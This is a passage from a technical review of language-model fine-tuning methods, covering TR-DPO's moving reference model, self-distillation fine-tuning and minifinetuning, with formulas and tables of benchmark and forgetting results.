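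where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The strength of the gradient is proportional to σ(−β × (student's margin − reference's margin)). This factor is 0.5 at the start, when the two models are identical. With β = 0.05, it falls to 0.27 when the student's margin is 20 larger than the reference's, and to 0.05 when it is 60 larger.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, connect this fading with overoptimisation, in which answers get worse as the student moves away from the reference. During DPO the probabilities of both answers usually fall, so probability must pass to answers that are not in the data. They suspect that the student cannot easily reverse this once the loss surface has flattened. Moving the reference brings the margins together and restores the gradient. Their method,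 TR-DPO, has two versions:

- soft update, at every step: reference ← α × student + (1 − α) × reference
- hard update, every τ steps: reference ← student

The soft update is the EMA rule with m = 1 − α, but the usual α of 0.6 or 0.8 makes it very different from the teachers in image models. The table gives each anchor's memory, calculated from its update rule.

| Anchor | Decay m | Half-life (steps) | Lag behind a steadily moving student (steps) |
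|---|---|---|---|
| GESTUR | 0.999 | 693 | 999 |
| WARP | 0.99 | 69 | 99 |
| TR-DPO, α = 0.1 | 0.9 | 6.6 | 9 |
| TR-DPO, α = 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| TR-DPO, α = 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

With α = 0.8, the reference is almost identical to the student, so the gradient factor stays close to 0.5 however much the student has changed. The gradient therefore does not fade as the student learns a preference. This probably explains why α = 0.9 and hard updates more often than every 16 steps made training unstable.

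Fixed references have another weakness that favours updating them during training. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues point to pairs for which the reference prefers the rejected answer. If the reference's margin is −10 and the student's has risen to −5, the gradient is already fading although the student still prefers the rejected answer. A reference that follows the student would restore the gradient, though the paper's argument concerns ordinary DPO.

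Gorbatovski and colleagues tested different speeds of the soft update on Llama 3 8B (2024), using DPO and two related losses, IPO and KTO. The table gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the answers.

| Reference | DPO (%) | IPO (%) | KTO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 18.2 | 14.4 | 14.2 |
| α = 0.1 | 17.2 | 15.1 | 18.0 |
| α = 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 | 18.2 |
| α = 0.6 | 23.0 | 22.4 | 20.7 |
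| α = 0.8 | 27.3 | 29.5 | 14.7 |

With DPO and IPO, results were better the faster the reference moved away from the initial model, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the benefit came from retaining that model. The sweep did not include decays near 0.999, so we don't know whether a slow teacher would help in a different way. The headline results are somewhat optimistic because they use α = 0.8, the best value for DPO and IPO on the same benchmark. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, the gain for DPO was smaller, from 15.9% to 21.3%.

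Results with fixed settings on smaller tasks were less consistent. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes on dialogue and summarisation with all three losses, and compared each update method with a fixed reference in these 18 settings. GPT-4 preferred the soft-update model more often in 10 of them and the hard-update model in 15. The hard update copied the student into the reference every 512 steps. Judging by the dataset and batch sizes, that is two copies in a dialogue run and one in a summarisation run, about 60 steps before the end.

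The benefit of a moving reference was clearest far from the initial model. When GPT-4 quality scores for the smallest Pythia model were plotted against KL divergence at several values of β, fixed and moving references did about equally well at low divergence. As the divergence grew, models with a moving reference reached a higher peak and deteriorated later than those with a fixed one.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested general abilities with MixEval, which combines questions from many other tests. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 averaged 74.7% before preference training, 75.7% after DPO, 76.1% with soft updates and 75.7% with hard updates. Some individual scores fell even though the averages rose. On the MATH questions, the original model scored 61.0%, DPO 65.2%, the soft update 59.0% and the hard update 51.6%. On the science questions of ARC, the hard update matched the original model's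 93.4%, while DPO fell to 89.0%. A moving reference improved answers to open-ended prompts but had no consistent effect on retained abilities.

### A teacher with a demonstration

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), by Shenfeld and colleagues, presents self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the same model is both teacher and student, with different inputs. The student receives only the question, while the teacher also receives an expert's answer and an instruction to respond in its own words. This uses in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

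1. The student writes an answer to the question.
2. The teacher, with the demonstration in its prompt, assigns probabilities to the tokens (words or parts of words) of that answer.
3. Training reduces the divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's.

Shenfeld and colleagues hypothesise that continual learning requires on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from its own answers. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning makes the model reproduce the expert's wording, including phrases it would rarely use itself. In SDFT the targets stay close to what the model would write, which should disturb its other abilities less. They found that the short instruction was enough to stop the teacher from simply copying the demonstration.

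In SDFT, the teacher differs from the student because it sees a demonstration, so the student could still learn from it even if both had the same weights. In Mean Teacher and the methods of Oh and colleagues and Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, the teacher differs from the student only in its weights. The difference in SDFT should shrink as the student learns to answer without the demonstration, which is a sign of success.

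*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* treats the choice of the teacher's weights as a separate design question. A frozen teacher cannot build on what the student learned in earlier tasks, but Zheng and colleagues found that with CLIP it still worked better as a teacher than the model from the previous task. Their teacher was not given a demonstration to improve its answers, so the result may not carry over to SDFT.

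SDFT depends on in-context learning, so a skill that the model cannot pick up from a demonstration will also be missing from the teacher's targets. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a closely related method, on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher sees privileged information such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. It cautiously describes the continual-learning result as a claim of near-seamless learning of new tasks without catastrophic forgetting.

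### Correcting a fixed teacher: minifinetuning

Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Minifinetuning*, keep the teacher frozen and correct its predictions instead. They adapt a model to a specialised kind of text with as few as 500 documents. For each token, the program takes the original model's probabilities and moves them towards the token that actually comes next. If the teacher's favourite token is wrong, the target is

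target = (1 − a) × teacher's probabilities + a × (all probability on the correct token)

a = (p_top − p_correct + τ) / (1 + p_top − p_correct)

where p_top and p_correct are the teacher's probabilities for its favourite token and for the correct one. This makes the correct token the favourite by a margin of exactly τ. (This τ is unrelated to the update interval in TR-DPO.) If the teacher is already right, the program raises the correct token's probability by τ, up to a maximum of 1. Belcak and colleagues use τ = 0.25, and τ = 1 gives ordinary fine-tuning.

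Suppose the teacher gives 0.6 to a wrong token, 0.2 to the correct one and 0.2 to all others together. Then a is 0.65/1.4, or about 0.46, and the target probabilities are 0.32, 0.57 and 0.11. CaRot in effect gives the true label the same share of every target, whereas with this correction the share depends on how wrong the teacher is. The student also never has to imitate the teacher's mistaken first choice, as it would with a fixed teacher.

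Belcak and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The table gives results for OpenELM 1.1B, a small open model, trained for 1,000 steps on 4 million tokens. Each pair of numbers shows the percentage fall in perplexity on the specialised text, then the percentage rise on general web text.

| Method | Medical papers | Legal texts | Mathematical web pages |
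|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 9.3 / 0.7 | 16.9 / 0.9 | 3.5 / 0.5 |
| LoRA | 8.2 / 1.6 | 9.8 / 1.3 | 2.3 / 0.8 |
| Minifinetuning | 8.2 / 0.2 | 13.6 / 0.3 | 2.6 / 0.1 |
| Replay of general text | 8.4 / 0.1 | 14.5 / 0.1 | 3.0 / 0.0 |

Minifinetuning removes most of the forgetting but loses between an eighth and a quarter of the improvement on the specialised text. Replay, which fills half of every batch with general text, does better on both measures but requires access to that text. LoRA forgets more than plain fine-tuning, although it protected CLIP well in the image experiments of Aminbeidokhti and colleagues.

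Even plain fine-tuning caused little forgetting in this comparison, under 1%, partly because Belcak and colleagues kept the version of each model with the lowest perplexity on held-out specialised text. They compared their method with replay and with methods that train few weights, none of which uses a moving teacher. The results therefore show that a fixed teacher can be enough for one round of adaptation, but not whether it is better than an EMA teacher.

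### Forgetting is not the same as shift

Most of the language experiments test whether a model trained for one purpose can still do other things. This is closer to the task sequences of Zheng and colleagues than to DomainBed, which keeps the task the same and changes the style of the picture. Belcak and colleagues measure how well the model predicts general web text, and Gorbatovski and colleagues test it on questions about science, mathematics and common sense. The out-of-distribution result of Chegini and colleagues is an exception.

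*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* uses "out-of-domain" to describe answers that are missing from the preference data, even if the question is familiar. In a toy experiment, a tiny network chose among nine possible sequences, and only the two in its preference pair counted as in-domain. DPO moved probability to the other seven, while TR-DPO moved it away from them. This sense of "out-of-domain" concerns which answers a model gives rather than whether it copes with a new kind of input.

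WARP measures forgetting by the KL divergence from the initial model, but a model can diverge a lot by completely changing its style without losing any knowledge. Tests of ability can miss forgetting, because a model that learns to follow instructions better can score higher even if it has lost knowledge. Llama 3 scored 32.8% on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible continuation of a story, after supervised fine-tuning and 62.3% after DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute such jumps to similar instruction formats in the preference data, not to better common sense. Some parts of MixEval are too small to be useful, and on two of them every model scored exactly 0%, 25% or 50%.

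A closer counterpart to the cartoon example would be to fine-tune a language model to answer questions about medical papers, then test it on questions about legal documents. Belcak and colleagues use both kinds of text, but they adapt a separate model to each and test each model only on the kind it was adapted to and on general web text.
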